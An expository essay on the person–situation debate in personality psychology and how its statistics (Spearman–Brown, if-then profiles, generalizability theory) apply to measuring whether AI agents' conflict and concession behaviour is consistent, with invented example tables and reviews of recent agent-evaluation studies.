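Seymour Epstein answered Mischel in 1979 by pointing out that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as one question is a poor test of a pupil's mathematics. He had people record their feelings and behaviour day after day. Records from one day correlated weakly with those from another, but averages over many days correlated strongly, often above .80.

The effect follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that each act reflects a lasting tendency plus everything particular to the occasion, and that the tendency accounts for a share *r* of the variation between people in single acts. Two single acts then correlate at *r*. If a researcher averages *k* acts, the tendency's contribution stays at *r*, while the contribution of the occasions shrinks from 1 − *r* to (1 − *r*)/*k*, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. The correlation between two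 such averages is the tendency's share of the total:

r(k) = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, uses the correlation between single acts to calculate the correlation between averages of several acts. If single acts correlate at .20, averages of 20 acts correlate at (20 × .20) / (1 + 19 × .20) = 4 / 4.8, or about .83. Averages of five acts correlate at about .56. So Mischel's low correlations are compatible with a lasting tendency that a researcher can measure quite precisely.

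Epstein's argument supports rank-order stability for averages. If the purchasing manager wants an agent to handle 2,000 supplier disputes a year, she needs to know which agent concedes least on average, and she can learn this from a long enough record. However, someone with one important dispute coming up cares about a single act, and averaging past acts doesn't make the next one less variable. Under the same assumptions, an average of *k* past acts correlates with one new act at √(r × r(k)). For 20 past acts and an *r* of .20, this is √(.20 × .83), or about .41. Even an endless record would raise it only to √.20, or .45. Someone above the median on an endless record would have only a 65 per cent chance of being above the median in the next dispute.

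The formula also assumes that the particulars of each occasion are independent noise. If they are systematic, the average hides the differences a user most needs to know about. A thousand more observations of agent A in Table 2 would establish its average of 50 per cent very precisely, but that average would still be a bad forecast for a dispute over a budget or a delivery date.

### Comparing situations with traits on one scale

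David Funder and Daniel Ozer replied in 1983 that critics had been comparing two different kinds of number. Personality researchers report correlations, while experimenters usually report that one group differed significantly from another, which shows that an effect exists but not how large it is. Funder and Ozer therefore converted some of social psychology's most famous experimental results into correlations. These included Stanley Milgram's studies, in which many people obeyed an experimenter's orders to give what they thought were dangerous electric shocks, and John Darley and Daniel Batson's study, in which seminary students in a hurry were much less likely to stop for a man who seemed ill. The situational effects were mostly between .30 and .40, about the same as the upper limit Mischel had given for traits.

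The same conversion applies to the Wall Street experiment. When two groups are equal in size and about half of all players cooperate, the correlation between group and choice equals the difference between the two cooperation rates. The original gap of 34.6 points therefore corresponds to a correlation of about .35. The later average of 14 points corresponds to about .14, which is close to the correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in Norway. Anyone who considers a correlation of that size too small to make traits worth studying should reach the same conclusion about labels.

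This reply succeeds against anyone who treats "the situation" as whatever traits leave unexplained. It doesn't show that traits and situations matter equally, because the size of an experimental effect depends on which conditions the experimenter compares. A threat to dismiss anyone who defects would produce a much larger correlation than a change of name. A modest correlation can also matter a great deal to whoever controls the situation. If renaming a meeting would cut its agents' concessions by 14 points, a company would surely do it, even though the new name would barely help it predict what any one agent would do.

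### Why context might select a model's behaviour

One version of the situational view, specific to language models, starts from how they are trained. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. To do this well, it has to infer from the preceding text what kind of document it is reading and what kind of character is speaking. Characters in different documents handle conflict differently. The lawyer in a courtroom drama attacks, the counsellor in a self-help book looks for what both sides need, and the junior employee in an email chain often gives way. A role in the prompt, the genre of the text or an opponent's tone may therefore determine which character the model plays, and with it the conflict mode.

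A simple way to write this down is to treat the model's behaviour as a mixture:

P(concede | context) = Σ P(character | context) × P(concede | character)

The model's overall concession rate is the average of its characters' rates, with each character counted in proportion to how likely the context makes it. Suppose there are only two characters, a helpful colleague who concedes in 80 per cent of disputes and a tough buyer who concedes in 20 per cent. If a friendly opening makes the colleague 90 per cent likely, the model concedes in 74 per cent of runs (.90 × .80 + .10 × .20). If a curt opening from a supplier makes the colleague only 20 per cent likely, the model concedes in 32 per cent. The model's weights and the two characters are the same in both cases. Real models need not keep a list of separate characters, so this example illustrates the argument, not the mechanism.

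A trait theorist can accept the formula but dispute the numbers. Developers train their models further to behave as one particular assistant, and if this makes the colleague at least 95 per cent likely in every context, the concession rate can vary only between 77 and 80 per cent. Experiments would have to show whether this further training has that effect in disputes. Cues still seem to matter: *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes how wording affects models' cooperation when payoffs are identical, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a wording that replaces "defect" with "exploit".

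A cue might also affect models for a different reason than it affects people. The name of a game seems to affect people mainly by changing what they expect the other player to do, which is why it had no effect when the second player already knew the first player's move. A model could respond to the name directly, because "Wall Street" tends to precede ruthless behaviour in the text it learned from. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by telling the model that the other player has already cooperated and then changing only the name. If the model still defects more often in the Wall Street Game, the name cannot be working by changing what the model expects, because the model already knows the other player's move.

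## The interactionist view: a stable pattern of varying with the situation

Suppose an experimenter runs that test on two models. One defects more often in the Wall Street Game than in the Community Game, even though it has been told that the other player cooperated, and does so whenever she repeats the test. The other cooperates equally often under both names. The first model's behaviour depends on a cue, as situationists would expect, but its sensitivity to the cue is also a lasting difference between the two models. Interactionists believe that much of what is stable about people has this form. They call a person's pattern of situations and responses an if-then profile.

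William Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) describes interactionism as a compromise. Interactionists agree with situationists that the immediate situation matters most for what somebody does at a given moment, but they think personality also exists and consists of differences in how people react to situations. The view therefore requires profile stability, but not level stability or a constant rank order. For example, agents A and B in Table 2 swap places between the budget and the delivery date, but both could still be entirely predictable.

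### From the situation to the act

Mischel himself later developed the best-known interactionist theory with Yuichi Shoda. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes personality as a network of thoughts and feelings. The network contains five kinds of unit: expectations and beliefs, emotions, goals and values, categories for interpreting events, and skills and plans for acting. When one unit becomes active, it activates some units and suppresses others. People differ in which units become active easily and in how strongly one unit affects another. These connections stay much the same from day to day, while the set of active units changes with the situation.

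One of their examples is an adolescent in a cafeteria queue who takes some spilled milk as teasing. Extended a little, it illustrates how the theory gets from a situation to an act:

1. The boy registers some features of the situation and misses others. He notices the milk on his shirt and people laughing, but not that the girl who spilled it looks horrified.
2. He encodes these features as teasing rather than as an accident.
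3. That interpretation activates expectations, feelings and goals. He expects worse if he does nothing, gets angry, and wants to save face.
4. These in turn activate plans that he is able to carry out, such as an insult or a joke, and what he does depends on which plans become most active.
5. His insult changes the situation. The girl, who was about to apologise, insults him back.

The steps overlap. For instance, anger makes the boy look for more signs of mockery, and finding them makes him angrier. A classmate with different connections might encode the spilled milk as an accident and ask for a napkin, but lose his temper when a teacher criticises him.

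Mischel and Shoda also simulated the theory on a computer. They gave 100 imaginary people different connections and exposed each of them to 15 situations. When they repeated this, each imaginary person's two profiles correlated at .66 on average. Some of the 100 also showed more of the behaviour overall than others, although the program contained no unit for a general disposition. Connections alone can therefore produce the differences in average behaviour that a trait theorist would attribute to a trait. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but not that people work this way. The .66 also depended on how much randomness Mischel and Shoda built in.

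An interactionist about AI agents needs only a stable link between the features of a dispute and the agent's observable behaviour. She doesn't have to assume that a language model has emotions or any of the other units.

### The summer-camp study

The main evidence for if-then profiles comes from a 1994 study of children's quarrels by Shoda, Mischel and Wright. They observed children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks at a residential camp. Earlier researchers had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. But a boy who shouts during woodworking may be reacting to teasing, which could just as easily happen at lunch. If so, how he reacts to teasing is a much better guide to his behavior elsewhere in the camp than how he behaves at woodworking.

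To find out which features of a situation mattered, the researchers asked children and staff to describe campers they knew, and collected the conditions in their answers, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether an encounter was friendly or unfriendly and whether the other person was an adult or another child. They then chose five situations: another child teasing, provoking or threatening the camper; an adult warning him; an adult punishing him with time out; another child approaching him in a friendly way; and an adult praising him.

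Most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised. To remove this shared effect, the researchers scored each child relative to the other children in the same situation, so that 0 was average and 1 was one standard deviation above average. They then divided each child's encounters into two sets, drew a profile of five scores from each set, and correlated the two profiles. This correlation ignores a child's overall level of aggression. If children differed only in that level, the ups and downs left in their profiles would be noise, and the correlations would average about zero.

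They averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk. One camper, Child 9, was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult warned him, but below average when another child approached him in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way and not especially aggressive when warned. According to the textbook caption *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, the two were about equally aggressive overall, so a counsellor who knew only their averages would have expected both to be aggressive in the same situations.

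The children also responded differently to different kinds of unfriendly encounter. Across teasing, warning and punishment alone, the average correlation was .48 for verbal aggression and .32 for physical aggression.

A trait theorist can explain some of this without if-then profiles. If some situations reveal aggressiveness more clearly than others, a generally aggressive child will stand out more in those situations in both sets of encounters. But that child should be above average everywhere. Child 9 was far above average in one situation and below average in another, which a single tendency doesn't easily explain. The study has other limits. According to the same caption, the children had emotional disturbances, so their profiles may be unusually pronounced. Each correlation rests on only five scores, so the averages are much more trustworthy than the figure for any one child. A correlation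 of .47 also leaves most of the variation in a second profile unexplained.

How much do such patterns matter compared with traits and with the situation itself? One can divide the score of person i in situation s into parts, much as the social relations model does for pairs of negotiators:

score(i, s) = m + a(i) + b(s) + c(i, s) + noise

The terms m and a(i) mean what they did there, and b(s) is the effect of situation s on everybody. The interactionist's term is c(i, s), the part of i's reaction to s that neither average explains. Repeated observations, like those at the camp, separate it from noise.

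*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* summarises two studies that estimated how much of the variation in the five broad personality traits comes from the person, the situation and the interaction between them. The interaction covers differences in how people respond to the same situations. For example, one student might be agreeable during a quarrel and disagreeable in a game, and another the reverse. Among Dutch and Italian students who described themselves in a wide range of situations, the person, the situation and the interaction each accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation. In a second Dutch study, which added peer reports, the person and the interaction each accounted for about 20 per cent and the situation for about 12. On these figures, the interaction that interactionists emphasise accounts for about as much variation as the stable differences between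 people that trait theorists emphasise.

### Traits as distributions

Fleeson reached a different kind of compromise by redefining a trait as a distribution of momentary states. For a few weeks, his participants carried handheld computers and rated several times a day, from 1 to 7, how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and so on they were being at the time. Each rating describes one state, and a person's ratings for each trait form a distribution with an average and a spread.

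Fleeson found that the typical person varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from one another. Yet those averages were stable, typically correlating at about .9 from one week to another. The textbook chapter *Traits and Types* points out that people's distributions of behaviour overlap so much that someone who is agreeable on the whole will sometimes be less agreeable than someone who usually isn't. The relative size of variation within and between people differs across studies. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), differences between people accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in extraverted states and 58 per cent for agreeableness, the trait closest to conflict handling.

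People also differ reliably in how much their behaviour varies. Two negotiators might both concede an average of 30 per cent of what they ask for, but one always concedes between 25 and 35 per cent while the other concedes anything from nothing to 80 per cent. On Fleeson's account they have different traits, even though comparing their averages would show no difference.

A distribution describes behaviour without explaining it, so Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole trait theory*, added a second half in which social-cognitive mechanisms produce the momentary states. These mechanisms include goals, beliefs and interpretations of events, so this half of the theory is close to Mischel and Shoda's network. The "whole" trait is the distribution together with the mechanisms that produce it.

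### Where the two theories predict different data

Agent A in Table 2 conceded in 80 per cent of runs over the budget, 20 per cent over the delivery date and 50 per cent over price. For simplicity, this example counts each rate as one state. If a second round of the same disputes gives 20, 80 and 50 per cent, the average and the spread are unchanged, so the distribution is stable. But the profile is reversed, with a correlation of −1 between the rounds, and Mischel and Shoda would have to conclude that the agent had changed. If the second round gives 60, 40 and 50 per cent instead, the profiles correlate perfectly, but the spread is a third of what it was.

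Stable if-then profiles would not refute whole trait theory, because the explanatory part of that theory allows for if-then links between situations and behavior. But it would seriously challenge Mischel and Shoda's theory if agents' overall distributions of behavior were stable while their profiles were not.

The theories also lead to different predictions when the mix of situations changes. If a company moved agent A to a job made up entirely of budget disputes, the agent's profile would predict its new concession rate, but its old distribution would not. For the same reason, part of the stability behind the .9 may come from people's surroundings, since they see the same boss and the same family each week. Mischel and Shoda suggest that people differ lastingly in the situations they meet, partly because they seek some out and provoke others. An experimenter can remove this problem with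 AI agents by giving every agent the same disputes.

### The objection that every agent has a profile

A language model with fixed weights, like any fixed policy, maps each context to an act or to probabilities of acts. If "consistent" means only that such a mapping exists, every such model is consistent, even one that concedes whenever the supplier's name has an even number of letters. A defender of the interactionist view can also explain away any apparent inconsistency. If the agent conceded to one colleague but not to another, the two must have differed in some way, and the defender can add that difference to the list of conditions.

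Saying that an agent follows some policy over a set of features implies nothing about how it will act in situations where it has not been observed. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible situations, and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ policies that specify "concede" or "hold out" in each situation. Five features give 32 situations and about 4.3 billion policies. After an observer has watched the agent in 20 different situations, 4,096 policies still fit the record, because the agent could either concede or hold out in each of the remaining 12 (2¹² = 4,096).

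The claim becomes testable if a researcher names a few features in advance and uses them to predict new cases. Two features give only four kinds of dispute, so 20 disputes are enough to see each kind five times and check whether the agent handles it the same way each time. The camp study does fairly well by this standard. The researchers chose two features and five situations before they computed any profile, and they compared separate sets of encounters, but both sets contained the same five kinds. It would have been a harder test to use the features of a sixth kind to predict how a child would react to it.

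In *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate participants in psychology experiments, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The model first turned a participant's profile into rules, each linking a cue from a fixed list to a tendency with a certain strength. One rule was that a risk of betrayal reduces cooperation under uncertainty, with a strength of 0.7. The software showed the model the experiment only after it had written the rules, so it couldn't invent a rule to suit the case. However, Deng and colleagues scored the simulated answers against summaries of group behavior, and good scores on that measure don't show that any individual has a stable profile.

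Successful prediction would answer the charge of emptiness, but not an older complaint about explanation. *Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* describes how psychologists define and measure traits by regularities in behaviour, then use the traits to explain those same regularities. If-then profiles are open to the same complaint. Saying that an agent gave way because it gives way to colleagues helps predict its behaviour but doesn't identify the cause. Mischel and Shoda try to supply the cause with goals and interpretations, but the camp profiles record only what children did, and many different networks of goals and interpretations could produce the same stable profile.

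### An agent that gives way to colleagues, but not on safety

In a hypothetical study, a researcher tests an AI agent that schedules work at a bottling plant and often disagrees with colleagues and suppliers. Before testing it, she writes down two features of a dispute: whether the other party is a colleague or a supplier, and whether giving way would put somebody at risk of injury. These features define four kinds of dispute, and she runs many of each kind with this agent and several others. She then runs the agent on new disputes about different matters, written by somebody else. All the figures are invented.

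Table 3. Concession rates (per cent)

| Dispute | Agent, earlier disputes | Other agents, earlier disputes | Agent, new disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague, no risk | 85 | 60 | 80 |
| Colleague, risk of injury | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Supplier, no risk | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Supplier, risk of injury | 5 | 30 | 0 |

The researcher can now compare three forecasts of the last column. A situationist would assume that the dispute matters more than the agent, use the other agents' rates, and be wrong by 24 points on average. A trait theorist would subtract 14 points from each of those rates, because this agent concedes about that much less than the others overall, and be wrong by 21 on average. A forecast from the agent's own profile is wrong by only 5. If all the agents had given way to colleagues and refused to take risks, the profile would have done no better than the situationist's forecast, and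 the researcher would have had no reason to attribute the pattern to this agent.

The researcher also has to check that she has named the right feature. She could add a dispute in which a colleague wants to run a forklift with its reversing alarm disconnected, described without the word "safety", and another in which a colleague wants to postpone the safety newsletter. An agent that gives way over the forklift but holds firm over the newsletter has a stable if-then profile, but it is responding to the word "safety" rather than to danger. A plant manager who had relied on Table 3 would discover this only when the agent gave way over a real hazard.

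Suppose instead that the agent refuses every risky request except those from the plant director. The researcher may well be right to add "unless the person is senior", but she can't confirm that exception with the cases that suggested it. She needs to test it on new disputes involving senior people.

### Four points in dispute

The three views make different predictions about four things that an experimenter can test on AI agents.

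1. Whether conduct carries over from one kind of conflict to another. Trait theorists expect the agent that concedes most over a budget to concede most over a price as well. Situationists expect the budget dispute to be a poor guide. Interactionists expect conduct to carry over where the two conflicts share the features an agent responds to, and think the order may reverse where they don't.

2. Whether mere wording changes conduct. Situationists expect it to, often by a lot. Trait theorists can accept a change of wording that moves every agent by a similar amount, but not one that reshuffles them. Interactionists expect some agents to be more susceptible than others, and the same agents to be susceptible next time.

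3. Whether conduct responds lawfully to real changes, such as a closer deadline or a stronger opponent. Here "lawfully" means that the same change moves an agent in the same direction each time. All three views allow for such responses. Trait theorists expect agents to keep their order as they respond, situationists expect most agents to respond alike, and interactionists expect each to have its own characteristic response. If an agent's responses are erratic, it has no profile for the interactionist to find.

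4. Whether an experimenter can know conduct in advance by asking. Trait theorists who use questionnaires have to think so, at least for averages. *How Stable, Really?* describes work by Fleeson and Gallagher in which people's answers generally predicted their overall level of the matching behaviour, even though they varied widely around it. Situationists doubt that such answers say much about a particular dispute. Interactionists suspect that the questions are too general, since, as *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* notes, two people with very different spreads can choose the same point on a scale. People may still know their own patterns. When Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students, those who called themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest, but their if-then profiles had an average stability of nearly .5, against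 almost nothing for the others. With AI agents, an experimenter can also specify a personality instead of asking about one, as Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, did in four kinds of dialogue.

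## How to measure the consistency of conflict strategies

To test these predictions, an experimenter first has to choose which kind of stability to measure, because each kind needs a different calculation. The invented agents in Tables 1 and 2 are good test cases for these calculations because the right answers are easy to see.

### A statistic for each kind of stability

The experimenter can measure repeatability with split-half reliability. She runs every agent many times on every dispute, randomly splits the runs for each agent–dispute pair into two halves, and calculates the concession rate in each half. She then correlates the two sets of rates across all the pairs. A high correlation means the rates don't depend on a few odd runs. Because each half has only half the runs, she uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full set.

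An agent's concession rate can be repeatable even when its individual runs are not. Agent C in Table 2 decides by coin toss, yet it will concede in close to half of 1,000 runs. How often two runs of the same dispute end the same way shows whether a single run is typical. Two runs match 68 per cent of the time for an agent with a concession rate of 80 per cent, and 50 per cent of the time for Agent C.

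She measures level stability by comparing averages. In Table 1 the average concession rate falls from 70 per cent over the budget to 10 per cent over price, so level stability is poor. In Table 2, A's and B's opposite shifts cancel out, so the average is 50 per cent in every dispute and level stability appears perfect. She should therefore also report how far each agent moves, regardless of direction. Between the budget and the delivery date, the agents in Table 2 move by 40 percentage points on average.

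To compare the agents' rank order across disputes, she correlates how often they concede in one dispute with how often they concede in another. In Table 1 the correlation is 1 for every pair of disputes. In Table 2 it is −1 between the budget and the delivery date. No correlation can be calculated for price, because all three agents concede equally often there.

To measure profile stability, the experimenter runs the whole set of disputes twice and correlates each agent's first profile with its second. As in the summer-camp study, the experimenter should first subtract the agents' average rate for each dispute to remove what they have in common. Without this step, every agent in Table 1 would seem to have a very stable profile of its own, but only because all three concede less over price. A's first profile would match B's as well as it matches A's second. After the subtraction, A's profile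 in Table 1 is +10 in every dispute, so it has no variation to correlate. In Table 2 it is +30, −30 and 0, so it can be correlated across the two runs.

Three disputes are far too few to measure consistency by correlating two profiles. If the profiles are unrelated and their values are normally distributed, their correlation over three disputes will still be above .8 or below −.8 about 41 per cent of the time. Over twelve disputes, this happens about 0.2 per cent of the time.

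*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) uses "stability" in a different sense, to mean how closely cooperation rates follow a smooth curve from round to round. Pairs of small language models played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, 100 times for each combination of model and framing. Lore and Heydari averaged the cooperation rate in each round and measured how far the ten averages strayed from a smooth curve. Letting the models exchange a message before each choice usually brought the averages closer to the curve. However, a model could follow a smooth curve under every framing and still cooperate far more under one than another. The measure would also rate players as very unstable if they all cooperated in odd rounds and defected in even ones, though their behavior would be entirely predictable.

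### Dividing up the variance

To compare the sources of variation with one another, the experimenter needs them on a single scale. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book, provides one. It uses the same equation as for people in situations, but gives every run its own noise term:

score(i, s, k) = m + a(i) + b(s) + c(i, s) + e(i, s, k)

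The run number is k, and e is whatever varies between runs of the same agent in the same dispute. The other terms are the overall average, the agent's effect, the dispute's effect, and the interaction between agent and dispute.

The overall average in Table 1 is 40. The agents average 50, 40 and 30, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10. The disputes average 70, 40 and 10, so their effects are +30, 0 and −30. Each figure in the table is exactly the overall average plus the agent's effect and the dispute's effect. For example, A's rate in the budget dispute is 40 + 10 + 30 = 80. There is therefore no interaction between agent and dispute. The variance due to agents is the average of their squared effects, (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 67. For disputes it is (900 + 0 + 900)/3 = 600. The agent therefore accounts for 10 per cent of the variance and the dispute for 90 per cent.

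The agents in Table 1 keep the same rank order in every dispute, even though the agent's share of the variance is only 10 per cent. A dispute that raises or lowers every agent's rate equally does not change their order, but an interaction can. A small agent share is therefore evidence against the trait view only if the interaction is large in comparison. In Table 2, every agent and every dispute averages 50, so the agent and dispute effects are both zero and all of the variance, 400 squared points, is interaction.

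The theory also estimates how far to trust an agent's average. With V for variance, n disputes and k runs of each, the two usual coefficients are

relative = V(agent) / [V(agent) + V(interaction)/n + V(noise)/(nk)]

absolute = V(agent) / [V(agent) + V(dispute)/n + V(interaction)/n + V(noise)/(nk)]

The relative coefficient is used to compare agents that faced the same disputes, and the absolute coefficient to estimate how much an agent concedes in disputes of this kind generally. With three disputes and enough runs to average out the noise, the agents in Table 1 have a relative coefficient of 1 and an absolute coefficient of .25. The purchasing manager can rely completely on the order of their averages. The risk officer learns little from agent A's average of 50 per cent, because three other disputes could have produced a very different average. He would need 36 disputes to reach an absolute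 coefficient of .80.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 30,859 runs in which AI agents attempted tasks such as programming and web browsing. The results depended heavily on what they counted as the agent. On the nine benchmarks in their main dataset, the relative coefficient was between .935 and .994 for ranking complete systems (a model plus its harness), but between .148 and .841 for ranking models across different harnesses. Adding tasks barely helped when the unreliability came from the harness. On one web-browsing benchmark, an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the coefficient for ranking models from .148 to just .153. They also found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

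These figures measure task success, and harnesses might affect conflict modes more or less than they affect success. But a study of conflict also involves choosing a harness, and a study that ranks models has to test each model in several.

### Why each dispute has to run more than once

Suppose three agents each toss a coin to decide whether to concede in a dispute, and an experimenter runs each dispute once with each agent. By chance, A concedes only over the budget, B only over the delivery date and C only over price. Each agent has conceded in one of the three disputes, and each dispute has produced one concession. Because the concession rate is the same for every agent and every dispute, all the variance appears to be interaction between agent and dispute, although it is all noise.

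With one run for each combination of agent and dispute, the data contain only the sum of the interaction, c, and the noise, e. Repeated runs separate the two because only the noise changes from run to run. The experimenter estimates the noise from the differences between runs of the same combination and divides it by the number of runs. Subtracting the result from the variation that agents and disputes leave unexplained gives an estimate of the interaction.

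Measuring consistency takes many runs. If an agent's true concession rate is 50 per cent, its observed rate over 10 runs has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so two identical agents can have observed rates of 30 and 70 per cent. Over 100 runs, the standard deviation falls to 5 points.

*Measure what Matters* (2025) lacks this separation. A language model played many different personas and chose how each would respond to workplace dilemmas. The persona accounted for about 4 per cent of the variance in responses and the dilemma for 39 per cent, leaving 57 per cent unexplained. The researchers note that this remainder probably includes interactions between personas and dilemmas, whose size matters to interactionists. They collected five responses for each combination of persona and dilemma but kept only the most common one, discarding the information that could have separated these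 interactions from random variation between responses.

Noise can account for a large share of the variance in agents' scores. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested 432 versions of agents, varying the model, instructions, time limit and other settings, and ran each version five times on each of four scientific tasks. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54 per cent of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same version. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five runs would raise the share of variance due to differences between versions from 46 per cent to about 81 per cent.

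The same agents yield different shares of explained variance depending on whether the analysis uses concession rates or single runs, each recorded only as "conceded" or "held out".

Table 4. Shares of the variance in the invented data (per cent)

| | Agent | Dispute | Interaction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, rates | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Table 1, single runs | 3 | 25 | 0 | 72 |
| Table 2, rates | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
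| Table 2, single runs | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |

The agent's share of the variance also depends on which disputes the experimenter chooses. If the experimenter replaced the price dispute in Table 1 with a second budget dispute with the same rates as the first, the agent's share would rise from 10 to 25 per cent, although no agent had changed. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) makes a related point about the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between groups instead of within them. When the groups are an agent's tasks, this share reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty as well as how consistent the agent is. Shares of variance from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

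Running the same text again measures only the model's random choices. An agent may also react to the wording of a dispute, but repetition won't reveal this because the wording is the same in every run. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two language models each rewrote complaints in the voices of different personas, and a decision system called Jev assigned probabilities to possible remedies. Complaint-specific reactions to a persona that appeared in both sets of rewrites accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variance in the probability of a monetary remedy. Another 39 per cent depended on the combination of complaint, persona and set of rewrites, and was probably mostly a reaction to wording. With only one set, nobody could have separated these two effects, and it would have been easy to mistakenly report a large interaction between complaint and persona.

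### The search for traits in 345,667 agent runs

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest application of these methods to AI agents so far. It collects 345,667 records of agent runs from 21 public benchmarks and, after filtering, analyses a sample of 27,803 runs, with at most 30 from any combination of model, task type and harness. The sample covers 80 models, 12 task types (including software engineering, web browsing, office work and dialogue) and 50 harnesses.

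They described each run by 318 features. For 211 of them, a language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing, and the features record how often each activity occurred, when, and what followed it. The other 107 describe the agent's wording, such as how often it wrote "we". For each feature they then fitted a mixed model, an equation that estimates several sources of variation at once:

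feature value = average + effect of task type + effect of harness + effect of model + residual

Estimating the effects together keeps a model's habits from being attributed to a harness that mostly runs that model. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the task and harness effects and kept a feature only if it passed three tests.

1. Stability. They split the runs of each model on each task type into random halves, correlated the halves and applied the Spearman–Brown formula. The result had to be at least 0.7, a conventional minimum for reliability.
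2. Consistency. They correlated the models' averages on one task type with their averages on another, for every pair of task types with at least four models in common. The average correlation had to be at least 0.3.
3. Discriminability. At least 0.10 of the remaining variance had to lie between models instead of between runs of the same model.

The stability test left 179 features, the consistency test 118 and the discriminability test 79. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that differences between people typically account for 0.20 to 0.40 of the variance in Fleeson's studies of momentary behaviour. A threshold of 0.10 is below that range, though the figure for the word "we" was 0.49.

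Zhao and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together across models, and found six factors. Planful models write what they will do next at almost every step, and deliberate models analyse what they have just seen before they act. The other four factors, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist, describe wording, and their names are broader than what they measure. A "responsible" model is one that often writes "we", "you" and "please", and a "talkative" model is one that writes full sentences, even if it writes only a few. When they repeated the whole analysis with each task type left out in turn, the planful and deliberate factors came back almost unchanged every time, while the absolutist factor was the least stable.

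The factors correlated only weakly with the models' descriptions of themselves on a Big Five questionnaire. The average absolute correlation was .11, and the correlation between being energetic and self-reported extraversion was .07.

This is good evidence that models differ in lasting ways in how they plan and write, even when the task changes. It supports the first premise of the trait view for those behaviours, but it implies much less about conflict.

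Because Zhao and colleagues removed the task and harness effects before the tests, their result concerns the models' rank order, not the level of each behavior. Planning could pass all three tests even if every model planned three times as often when programming as in dialogue. Applying the same procedure to Table 1 would subtract the effect of each dispute and show a perfectly consistent trait of conceding, which would not help the risk officer.

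The consistency threshold is also about the level that Mischel cited as evidence against traits. Zhao and colleagues chose it for that reason, so that a feature had to be at least as consistent across tasks as human traits usually are across situations. But Mischel's critics replied that correlations look low when each measurement comes from a single act. Zhao and colleagues correlated averages over many runs, and averaging had already removed much of the noise, so a correlation of .3 in their study is weaker support for a trait than .3 between single acts. The features that passed were often well above the threshold, however. Of the 79, 37 had an average correlation between task types of .50 or more, and the tendency to go on planning from one step to the next reached .65.

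Finally, the filtering removed 2,162 runs that involved several agents, so the study has no conflicts between agents. Some of the dialogue tasks might involve disagreements with users, but none of the 318 features records whether an agent gave way. The closest thing to a measure of cooperativeness is the "responsible" factor, but an agent can write "we" and "please" throughout a negotiation without conceding anything.

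The mixed model also has no term for the interaction between model and task. Of the 179 features that were stable within a task type, 61 failed the consistency test. These 61 would interest an interactionist most, because a model that reliably plans more than others when programming and less than others in dialogue has an if-then profile. Zhao and colleagues were looking for traits, so they dropped these features. The features are only candidates for stable profiles, because some of the correlations between task types rest on very few models and differences between harnesses could also contribute.

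The individual scores should be read with some caution for two reasons. On 56 steps that a person also labelled, the labelling model agreed with the person only moderately better than chance, with a kappa of .30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random errors would make models look more alike than they are, but a labeller that mislabelled one developer's phrasing as planning would create a false difference that recurred on every task. The table also lists Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a release date in its name and once without. If both entries are the same model, it scored 2.4 standard deviations above average on the absolutist factor in one and 0.7 below average in the other.

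### A design for conflict

A study should score conflict modes from what agents do. In the budget dispute, for example, threatening to go to the finance director would count as competing, and asking what marketing needs the money for would count as collaborating. The experimenter should write these rules before seeing any results and apply them to each turn.

In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) measured strategy by classifying what was said in disputes over a sports jersey as appeals to interests, rights or power. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to the mix of strategies in 248 human disputes. They also found that about half of a Gemini model's disputes ended in a walkout, while Claude's almost never did. But each model played both buyer and seller, so these rates don't show whether a model walks out readily or provokes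 its opponent into walking out.

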